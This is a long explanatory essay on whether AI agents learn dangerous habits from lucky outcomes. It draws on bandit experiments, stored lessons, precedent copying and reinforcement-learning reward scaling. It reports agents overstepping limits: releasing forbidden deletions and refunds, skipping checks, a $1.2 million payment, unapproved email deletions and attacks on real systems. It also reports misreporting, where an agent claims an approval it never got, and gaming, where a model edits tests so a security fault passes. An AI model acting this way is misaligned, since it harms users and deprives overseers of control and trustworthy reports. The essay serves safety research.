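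Experience can also make people too cautious. Mark Twain observed that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this pattern the *hot stove effect*. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so if a good option turns out badly at first, they stop trying it and never discover that it is better than it looked.

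Suppose an option pays +1 on 95% of attempts and −10 on the rest, for an average gain of 0.45, and the alternative always pays 0. If everyone gives up the option after their first loss, more than half will quit within 14 attempts. People who underrate the option get no more information about it because they stop using it, whereas those who overrate it keep using it and eventually learn its true value.

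Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias remains when people try a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it, and that it affects most learners who update their beliefs correctly, by the rules of probability. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias by giving risky and new options more of a chance, but Denrell and March point out that an organisation that learns this way will also stay longer with options that really are bad.

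*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* attributes the underweighting of rare events to reliance on small samples. It attributes the hot stove effect to reliance on recent experience when people see only the payoff of the option they chose. If they also see what the other option would have paid, they keep learning about an option after they stop choosing it, and the hot stove effect becomes much weaker.

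An operation with a clean record has had no failures, so the hot stove effect cannot have made its operators too cautious. But if other operators quit after one failure, the records of those who remain are misleading in the same way as if the failure had killed those who quit.

### Language models in the button game

A language model can change its behaviour in response to text in its current input, without any change to its weights. This is called *learning in context*, and it lets researchers give a model the same games they give people by showing it the results of earlier rounds.

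Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models from 2024. In the main task, each agent chose 100 times between option A, which always paid 0, and option B, which paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 per round. The agents did not know the probabilities, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. They received the history either as a conversation that grew with each round or as a full list of past results repeated in every prompt. Horowitz and Plonsky ran 40 agents for each combination of model and format and compared them with people recruited online.

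A second task reversed the payoffs, so that option B paid −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1. Option B now gained 0.1 per round on average, and anyone who underweighted the rare gain would wrongly avoid it.

| Who chose | Took the losing gamble (+1 or −10) | Took the winning gamble (−1 or +10) | Losing gamble: choices matching whichever option had just paid more |
|---|---|---|---|
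| People | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 85% | 14% | 94% |

Overall, the models chose like people with a somewhat stronger bias, but their round-by-round behavior was quite different. They mostly picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round. Option B beats zero in 90% of rounds, so an agent that follows this rule will take the losing gamble about 90% of the time. After a loss of 10, the models rarely chose the gamble in the next round, but one round later they chose it about as often as if the loss had not happened. Avoiding the gamble for one round didn't help them, because a loss was no more likely in that round than in any other.

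People were more likely to switch options after the gamble lost, whichever option they had chosen. Those who had just lost 10 left the gamble 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a win. Those who had chosen the safe option and watched the gamble lose 10 switched to it 58% of the time, compared with 48% after watching it win. Psychologists had seen this pattern before and describe it as surprise triggering change, but the models showed no sign of it.

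The 49% in the table reflects frequent switching, not better learning. In that format, GPT-4o mini switched options whenever its last choice did not pay a positive amount. Since the safe option always paid 0 and the gamble usually paid −1, it switched almost every round. Another task gives the clearest evidence that the models followed the last result. One option paid 9 in half of the rounds and the other paid 6 in the other half, so the better option came out ahead only half the time. In the conversation format, both models chose the previous round's winner 100% of the time, rounded to the nearest percent, and took the better option in only about half of the rounds, compared with 65% for people.

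Horowitz and Plonsky note that agents given the full list could have worked out each option's average payoff and did not. But the average is a poor guide in this game, because the gamble is only slightly unfavourable and its payoffs vary widely. After 100 rounds, someone who averaged every result perfectly would still find the losing gamble ahead 45% of the time. The models' 74% to 90% is well above that, but it should be compared with close to half rather than with zero. The agents also had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to calculate.

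Some of GPT-4o mini's apparent failure to learn from outcomes may also come from a general weakness in choosing between gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports choices between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds. When the gamble was worth less than the sure amount, GPT-4o mini still took it 54% of the time. Six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so between 0.2% and 11% of the time.

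No one seems to have published a rerun of the button game on newer models, so the result describes two small models that are several generations old. It does show that a model's total can resemble people's even when the process behind it is quite different. A remedy designed for people, such as reminding them of older losses, may not work on a model that already has every loss in its prompt.

### When the model sees only its own payoff

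Models behave differently when they do not see what the other option would have yielded. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose 100 times between two planets to search for gold. In one version, each planet held gold in 25% of rounds, so neither was better. People in an earlier experiment had split their visits evenly. With the least random settings, in at least 90% of its runs, each model chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds. After finding nothing, the models changed planet only 3% to 9% of the time.

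When one planet held gold in 75% of rounds and the other in 25%, the language models found the better one and chose it at least 95% of the time under the same settings, but they hardly ever checked the other again. Wang and colleagues fitted the choices with a standard learning model in which an option's estimated value moves part of the way towards each new payoff. In the version with equal planets, the language models' estimates moved only 9% to 22% of the way. They almost always chose the planet with the higher estimate, so an early lucky find could determine their choices for the rest of the run.

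This is close to the opposite of following the last result. It is also not the hot stove effect, since the models stuck with their choice after a disappointing result. The type of feedback may explain the difference from Horowitz and Plonsky's results. When the payoffs for both options are shown, the latest round always reveals which did better, but when only the chosen option's payoff is shown, a model that finds an empty planet can't tell whether the alternative would have been better. The models and the wording of the task also differed, so this explanation is a guess. The planets never produced a rare, large loss, so it remains unknown whether these models would also have stuck with their choice after one.

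A record of failure in the prompt can also make some agents more likely to repeat the failure, for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models used as agents often repeat a tool call that has just failed. Language models tend to copy wording from their input, which includes the exact wording of the failed call. In the test, the call was never the model's single most likely next step before it failed, but it was in a large share of cases afterwards.

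### Reasoning models and lists of payoffs

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models, including several versions saved partway through training, on three pairs of gambles, each posed once as gains and once as losses. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. To compare stated odds with outcome histories, the researchers gave a model either the probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, then had it choose once. They compared the answers with those of 360 people and with an ideal chooser that always picks the higher expected payoff.

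The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the ideal chooser's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. When a list of payoffs replaced the odds, the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed somewhat more. The conversational models' choices changed a great deal and moved much further from the ideal.

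Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for most of the gap between the groups. Among open models released both with and without that training, the version with it was consistently closer to the ideal chooser. But the protection was weaker in open models than in the leading commercial ones. Nearly all the open reasoning models also shifted their choices sharply when they were given a list of outcomes instead of the odds.

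The details of these results suggest that conversational models do not underweight rare events. Ge and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices to estimate how it weighted probabilities, where 1 means that it used them unchanged and higher numbers mean that it underweighted small ones. With lists of payoffs, the three leading reasoning models scored 0.99 or 1.00. Three of the four leading conversational models scored between 0.72 and 0.82, so if anything they gave rare outcomes too much weight, and the fourth scored 0.98.

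The larger change was that the conversational models chose less consistently with lists, coming much closer to picking at random. The fitted curves also described them poorly, so the exact scores are not very trustworthy. But the experiment does show that these models become unreliable when they have to extract probabilities from a list.

A weakness of that kind should be easier to fix than a stubborn bias. Most models did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, and asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of them closer to the ideal choice. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. An agent that can reason at length, or run a short program to count its failures, should be able to read a list correctly. But the rarest outcome in the study had a probability of 10%, far higher than that of the failures that worry people who run rockets or reactors.

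### What the games leave out

None of these experiments directly tested the effect of a clean record. In Horowitz and Plonsky's losing gamble, the chance of getting through all 100 rounds without a loss is about 1 in 38,000, so practically every agent saw several losses. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes a test closer to real work, in which a model accepts or declines nine programming contracts one at a time and sees the results of its earlier attempts. But the researchers chose contracts that the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete, and each failure cost it only a dollar.

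After a clean record, an agent that follows the last result and one that averages every result perfectly will both carry on. Whether that is right depends on the size of a loss that has not happened yet. In the game with payoffs of +1 and −10, the gamble is worth taking if the failure rate is below 1 in 11. After 24 successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated rate of 1 in 26, so continuing is reasonable. If a failure lost 1,000 instead of 10, the rate would have to be below 1 in 1,001, and by the same rule it would take 1,000 straight successes to justify continuing. The records from the two games would look identical after 24 successes. To tell the games apart, an agent needs to know the size of the possible loss and have a starting estimate of the failure rate from similar cases, and the button games provide neither.

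The buttons also return only a payoff, whereas the shuttle's engineers had burned seals to examine and the people in the near-miss experiments read about narrow escapes. The button game therefore can't show whether a model that follows recent payoffs would take a warning sign in an engineering report seriously or ignore it.

In all of these games, a player who loses keeps playing. An agent in the losing gamble lost about ten times in 100 rounds, so even one that forgot each loss within two rounds had repeated chances to relearn that losses happen. When the first failure destroys the vehicle or deletes the only copy of the data, an agent that becomes careful only after a loss will be too late to prevent it.

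## Does one lucky or permitted action change what an AI agent does next?

People show *outcome bias* when they judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. NASA's reviewers did something similar when they took the safe return of a shuttle with burnt O-rings as a sign that the decision to launch had been sound. An AI agent could make this mistake after a single run, and could carry it into later runs if it writes down what it thinks it learned.

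Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a doctor performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger gap. The gap appeared even among people who said the outcome should not count.

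As Baron and Hershey note, an outcome can be legitimate evidence when the odds are unknown, as they were for the player who picked one of two revolvers. Researchers testing an agent for outcome bias therefore have to tell it the odds first.

### A lesson from one unlucky run

A *stored lesson* is a short piece of advice that an agent writes after one run and reads before a later one. Lessons let an agent learn from experience without changing the model's weights, but they tend to accumulate. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of work by three AI agent tools on one person's files. Any mistake that could plausibly recur had to lead to a written rule or an automatic check, and nothing retired the old ones automatically. When Aliabadi replayed five past failures on a newer model, it finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure no longer occurred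 even without the fix. The study was small, with three runs per condition, but it shows how a lesson can stay in use after the reason for it has gone, and a lesson that was wrong from the start could last just as long.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance results affect the lessons models write. Each of 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices, came with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log recorded how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki chose these numbers so that no single result could change which tool was better. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would have lowered the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

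For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent picked one of the tools, and assigned it either a success or a temporary error. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item was the lesson, one written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the plan before collecting the data, and 11 models gave 90,084 valid answers.

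After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that read an irrelevant fact instead did so only 0.4% of the time, although they also had the information that the better tool had just failed. So the latest result alone hardly affected these models' choices, whereas it did affect those of the small models in the button game. The lesson alone also had little effect. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

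The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The last two columns show the effect of changing the instructions for writing the lesson.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant fact | Lesson written with a note on judging decisions | Lesson written with one instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
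| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

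Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences could come from the writing or the reading. Nakayashiki's examples suggest that both matter. Claude Opus 5.5 called one failure "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Grok 4.7 gave bad advice when it wrote that "historical success rate is a weak tie-break", because its log showed 155 successes in 180 runs for one tool and 119 in 180 for the other. Qwen 3.8 Max gave more sensible advice to try the other tool in the same run if the first one returned an error. But the next session applied this advice to a new run, before anything had gone wrong, and started with the worse tool. Nakayashiki did not measure how common each kind of error was.

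Some of the 11.6% may not be mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, and the lesson raised the choice of the worse tool by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the rise was about 18 points. Without that information, a model can reasonably suspect that a tool that has just failed is still broken. But models with the same log and the same news of the failure rarely switched unless they also read the lesson, which contained no further observations about the tools. Models that read it might have assumed it did, since they knew only that the memory came from earlier runs.

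### A lesson from one lucky run

The O-ring decisions were closer to the opposite case, in which a poor choice turns out well. When the agent in the scripted run had picked the worse tool and it had worked, models that read the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those that read an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki also compared these figures with the results when the worse tool had failed, and estimated that the lesson from a lucky success had an effect of 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to a real effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

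This result is encouraging, but it covers a narrow situation. The models had a log of hundreds of runs in which the worse tool had failed 30% to 50% of the time. One more success from that tool was unsurprising, and the other tool's record was clearly better. NASA had no comparable record, since it had only 24 flights to judge from.

Each model also read only one lesson, once, so Nakayashiki did not test what happens when a model reads 20 lessons that all report success with the same shortcut. An agent that keeps its lessons could build up such a series, much as the shuttle's reviewers had a growing series of approvals to cite.

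The worse tool also had no advantage. A risky shortcut normally saves time or money on every run, which gives an agent a reason to keep using it. In a test closer to the O-ring pattern, the risky tool would be slightly faster, its failures would be rare but severe, and the model would have only a short record to judge from.

Nakayashiki suggests ReasoningBank's instructions may help explain why bad luck had more effect than good luck. After a failure, they have the model explain why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two changes. The first added a three-sentence note with instructions to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, and a reminder that one outcome is not by itself evidence for or against it. This cut the average rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6%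 to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which cut the rate to 3.1%. Neither change made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4.

Both changes could have a drawback that this experiment was unable to show, because every failure in it was a temporary error that gave no information about the tool. An agent told to discount single outcomes might also discount a real warning sign, such as a burnt O-ring.

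Two models that resisted planted orders were still misled by lessons they had written themselves. Kimi K3 never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Testing them only for obedience to planted orders would have missed the problem.

### Copying an earlier action

An agent can also repeat an action in a situation where it is no longer safe, without inferring anything from the first outcome. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that could run on a user's device and make the final check before an irreversible step. A larger model in the cloud sends the small agent a queue of ten requests, such as deleting old files or approving refunds. For each request, the agent can carry it out (called *releasing* it), skip it or ask the user.

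Some items are off limits. A file may be under a legal hold, so the company has to keep it for a legal case, or a refund may be above the agent's limit and lack a manager's approval. The agent's instructions do not state these rules, so it has to work them out from each item's record.

The seventh item in every queue was off limits. In half of the queues, the third item was ordinary. In the other half, the third item had the same kind of restriction as the seventh, but someone with authority had lifted the restriction, so the agent was right to release the item. An agent that judged each item by that item's own record would treat the seventh item the same way in both kinds of queue.

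All 13 models released the forbidden item more often after a third item whose restriction had been lifted than after an ordinary one. The worst was Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, whose safe rate (the share of sessions without a violation) fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 99% to 70%. By contrast, Seed-OSS-36B made no violations in 1,536 sessions with an ordinary third item and four in 1,536 sessions where the third item's restriction had been lifted.

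Tian and colleagues report each model at the sampling setting that produced its largest effect, so these numbers are close to the worst case. At a setting they used for every model, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, but the effect also appeared with reasoning on, in a standard test of customer-service agents for a phone company. In that test, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning sometimes broke a rule against restoring certain suspended lines. It did so in 5% of sessions after an ordinary action and in 62% after correctly restoring a similar line. Three other models showed smaller increases.

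The risk grows if the cloud model sends the same queue again. Over ten attempts, each in a new session, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had a 75% chance of releasing the forbidden item at least once when the queue contained the lifted restriction, compared with 18% when it didn't.

### What the edited histories show

To find out what the agents were responding to, Tian and colleagues edited the record of the session. They took cases in which the agent had correctly released the third item and changed only that action, so the record showed the agent skipping the item even though the notice that the restriction had gone was still there. This made the agent more likely to skip the seventh item in all seven models in the main version of the test. When the edited record showed the agent asking the user instead, it became more likely to ask. The same edit to an ordinary third item had only about a fifth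 as much effect on how often the agent skipped the seventh. The agents were largely copying what they had done with the item that looked most similar.

A second edit removed the third item and the agent's response to it. In cases that had ended in a violation, this cut the probability of the violation by more than 90% for two of the Qwen models, but by only about a quarter to a third for GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade-2. The latter two often released the forbidden item after an ordinary third item too, so copying only partly explains their violations.

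Writing each item's current status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, and worked better than restating the rule. The agents could apply the rule when told an item's status, but after the earlier release they often failed to check the status themselves.

The effect was stronger when the permitted and forbidden items were more alike. In one test, Qwen3.5-4B never approved a forbidden $2,400 refund when it had not approved an exception earlier. It approved the refund 14% of the time after correctly approving a $210 exception, and 56% of the time after correctly approving one for $2,150.

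One earlier release was enough to change what the agents did next, and three more added little. This is evidence against the idea that the agents were inferring safety from a record of success, because four successes are stronger evidence than one and should have had a larger effect. The agents also had no such record, since the session might show that a deletion had gone through but not whether it had caused any harm.

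Some agents later reported an approval that they had not received. After deleting a file still under a legal hold, granite-4.2-8B wrote in its summary that "files with legal-hold tags also had hold-status released by Legal", but the legal department had released only the earlier file.

This resembles part of Vaughan's account of the O-rings, in which each decision to accept damage became a precedent for the next. In both cases, an earlier approval took the place of a fresh look at the item. But NASA's officials also cited the safe returns as evidence, while the small agents made no such argument. The agents' first decision was correct, so an auditor looking for the original mistake would not find one.

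If an agent is only copying its last action, teaching it that a few successes prove little would not help. It would help more to make the agent look up each item's status, or to hide its earlier decisions before it judges the next item. When Tian and colleagues tried hiding earlier decisions, it removed most of the effect across seven models, but it failed for granite-4.2-8B and made the agents ask the user more often. Further training on a less affected model's decisions worked in all 11 models that received it.

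Larger models can copy bad behaviour too. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 100 scenarios in which the record showed earlier harmful actions and the model had to choose the next step. With a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent, every flagship model that had previously made no unsafe choices made them at least 90% of the time. The instruction did not have this effect without the harmful record. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed its behaviour after one harmful action in the record and GPT-5.5 after three, while smaller reasoning models from the same families were mostly unaffected. The instruction makes this case more artificial than the one Tian and colleagues studied, where the agents copied themselves without being asked to be consistent.

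### When a permission becomes a rule

A stored lesson can carry a permission from one session into another. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent first asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent then wrote itself a note, which the researchers loaded into a new session with much higher stakes. In one example, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

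Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of these high-stakes sessions. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of sessions and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The user had only asked the agents to stop requesting confirmation, but they also skipped safety checks that they could have run without disturbing the user.

The notes usually left out the circumstances of the original permission. Liang and colleagues used a model to rate 599 notes, and it rated 93% as broader than what the user had said. Agents given the original conversation instead of the note also took unsafe actions, though usually fewer.

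To some extent the agents were being obedient, since a note that the user never wants to confirm anything reads like an order. A second experiment avoids this explanation. Agents first repaired ten outdated software tests, correctly, by changing each test to match the program. They then faced correct tests for broken programs, including one that gave unknown users administrator powers. When Claude Sonnet 5 had its own notes from the repairs, in 82% of cases it changed the test so that the test no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without any memory. Transcripts of the same repairs had almost no effect. Here the damage came from turning a series of correct repairs into a general rule, whereas in the experiments by Tian and colleagues the record of a single action was enough.

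### Do agents cite their past success?

A limited search of incident reports from 2026 found no agent that gave earlier success as its reason for taking a risk. One incident did follow a clean record, but the person involved had more reason to rely on that record than the agent did. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her real email account after running it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages without her approval. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction when it condensed the inbox's contents to fit the model's memory. When Yue asked about the deletions, the agent's reply acknowledged breaking her rule and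 did not mention the weeks of good behaviour.

Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and its systems were reachable. Neither model justified the risk by saying that similar actions had gone well before.

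These explanations are weak evidence of what drove the behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A search for agents that cite past success would also miss the copying that Tian and colleagues found, because those agents explained their violations by citing approvals that nobody had given.

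## Would training on outcomes teach an AI agent the same mistake?

An agent that follows a stored lesson or copies its last action is responding to text in its input, and removing that text will often stop the behavior. Training changes the model's weights, so what the model learns carries into every copy of it and every later run.

Companies train many agents by *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts a task many times, choosing its actions partly at random, and a program or another model scores each run. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights so that the actions in high-scoring runs become more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely.

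NASA's reviewers had to draw a conclusion from each safe return before it could affect the next launch, but reinforcement learning makes an action that precedes a good score more likely whether or not the agent has any view about its risk. A trained agent might even describe a danger accurately and still take the risk, like the students in Barron and Ursino's experiment who overestimated the chance of a large loss but kept pressing the risky button.

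### A shortcut that usually works

Suppose an agent that maintains databases can skip the backup before each change. Skipping it saves time worth 1 point per run. Once in 10,000 runs, the change goes wrong and the agent loses 20,000 points because there is no backup. That loss averages 2 points per run, so skipping the backup is worth 1 − 2 = −1 point per run, compared with 0 for making it.

If a batch includes 1,000 runs that take the shortcut, there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. Every shortcut run then scores 1 and every careful run scores 0, so most updates wrongly make the agent more likely to skip the backup.

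The average update is still correct. Ten batches include 10,000 shortcut runs and, on average, one failure. Nine of the batches add 1,000 points each in the shortcut's favour. The tenth adds 1,000 and subtracts 20,000, for a total of −10,000 across all ten, or −1 per run. The simplest training algorithms change the agent's behaviour in proportion to such totals, so they will make the agent less likely to take the shortcut if developers count the full harm of failures and sample enough runs. If the agent kept taking the shortcut at the same rate, the total would have a 63% chance of being negative after 10,000 shortcut runs and a 93% chance after 100,000.

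The danger is that training ends before the agent meets a failure. After five batches, there is a 61% chance that the agent has never met one and that every update has strengthened its tendency to skip the backup. If the company then used the agent for a million runs and the agent always skipped the backup, it would cause about 100 failures. Longer training partly corrects the problem, because an agent that skips the backup more often will meet a failure sooner.

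### Capped and scaled penalties

One enormous penalty can disrupt much of what an agent has learned, so developers have a good reason to limit penalties. But if they cap the penalty for a lost database at 10 points, the shortcut appears to be worth 1 − 10/10,000, or +0.999. More runs only make the training settle more reliably on this wrong answer. The shortcut would look bad only if the cap were above 10,000. Pass-or-fail scoring has the same effect as a very low cap, because a run with a trivial error and a run that destroys the data both score 0.

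A less obvious limit comes from GRPO, a widely used training method. It runs the agent several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each run's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives 16 or more as a practical group size. The scaled scores always add up to zero, and their squares add up to the number of runs, a property *TRiMS* (2026) points out for pass-or-fail scores. In a group of 16, no single loss, however large, can therefore count for more than the square root of 15, or about 3.87, standard deviations.

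Suppose 8 of the 16 runs skip the backup. If none of them fails, the shortcut runs get a scaled score of +1 and the careful runs get −1, a gap of 2. If one fails, that run gets −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each, so the shortcut runs average about 0.5 below the careful ones. A loss of 200,000 points would give almost exactly the same scores. Only about 1 group in 1,250 contains a failure, so the shortcut runs score nearly 2 higher on average, and again more sampling doesn't help.

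Scaling also magnifies small gains. Even if skipping the backup saved only a hundredth of a point, training on a group without a failure would reinforce skipping it just as strongly. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes this as giving every group "the same speaking volume".

Rare failures still count after scaling. With pass-or-fail scores, one failure among 15 successes gets the full −3.87. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) finds that as a model improves, its few remaining failures receive larger but less frequent corrections. However, scaling removes the difference between a small loss and a disaster. A group in which every run scores the same produces no update, so if an agent already takes the shortcut every time, a group without failures doesn't reinforce the shortcut further. *PAPO* (2026) found that during one model's training, the share of runs with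 no effect on the update rose from about 40% to 69%.

Some developers subtract the average but skip the division, as Mehta and Chen did in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). This preserves the size of a loss, if nobody has already capped it. Skipping the division may also help with agents that seldom succeed at long tasks, for which *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that the division alone could determine whether training collapsed.

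### Practising failures in simulation

A developer can let an agent fail thousands of times in a simulator, replay the same failure with different responses, and make a rare failure happen often, whereas NASA could not destroy shuttles on purpose to find out how they fail.

If a simulator produces too many failures, the agent may become too cautious. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to measure rare harmful answers, corrects for this by weighting each run by its true probability divided by its simulated one. Suppose the developer raises the failure rate when the backup is skipped from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so that 1,000 shortcut runs include about 100 failures. A failure then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and a success gets 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The weighted average is −1, the shortcut's true value, and a batch without a failure is now practically impossible.

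Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed an algorithm that adjusts the simulated failure rate as it learns. They tested it on a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm settled on about one simulated failure per link every 54 days. It quickly found the long-run value of the network plan, while the standard method converged slowly and its estimates varied widely. In a smaller test with a rare event of probability 1 in 1,000, the standard method did worse even when it ran 2,300 steps for each step of the new one.

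The method works only if the developer knows the true failure rate and the failures don't depend on what the agent does, so it can't be used for a shortcut that causes its own failures. Frank and colleagues used it to evaluate a fixed plan, not to improve one. *FIRE* (2022) later applied the same weighting to an agent that learns how to move computing work around a network.

Often nobody knows which conditions cause a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for them using failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They trained a second network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the finished agent on the conditions it rated most dangerous. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body and had to keep it standing. Random testing took about 110,000 attempts to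 make it fall, and the search took 33. For an agent driving a simulated racing car, random testing took 1,000 attempts to find a failure and the search took 5.

Developers can add the failures they find to later training. The same predictor can also help estimate the overall failure rate, because importance sampling corrects for having chosen dangerous cases. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of estimate to long sequences of decisions. But the search for dangerous cases depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures.

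All of these methods depend on a simulator that can produce the failure. A simulator built on the booster designers' assumptions would have shown no O-ring erosion, no matter how many launches it simulated.

### Experiments in which a check disappeared

No published experiment seems to have trained a language-model agent on a shortcut with rare, very severe failures and measured whether the agent dropped the precaution. Such an experiment would vary the failure rate, the cap on penalties and the number of runs. The calculations above predict the results, but habits from earlier training could make a real agent more or less careful than predicted. The closest existing experiments involve checks that earned no reward during training.

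Saying "I don't know" is one such check. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems that all had answers. Each prompt told the model to say so if it didn't know the answer, but only a correct answer earned a reward. On three sets of unanswerable questions, some with a key fact missing, the trained models gave an "I don't know" response at most 16% of the time, and in most cases 1% or less.

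When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for saying they didn't know, three of the four models did so on 70% to 99% of the test questions. The fourth, a small model specialised in mathematics, improved much less. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell, usually by a few percentage points but by as much as 10 on one small test. The training oversampled unanswerable questions without using weights to correct for it, so these questions may have been more common in training than they really are.

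*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in an agent that used tools. When the only tool for a task failed permanently, the agent often remarked that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer. Its training had never included a task where stopping was correct. Lv and colleagues also trained a version on worked examples instead of rewards. Adding examples of several kinds of trouble raised its correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.6%. Adding only errors that the agent could recover from left them at 1.7%, so practising one kind of failure did not prepare it for another.

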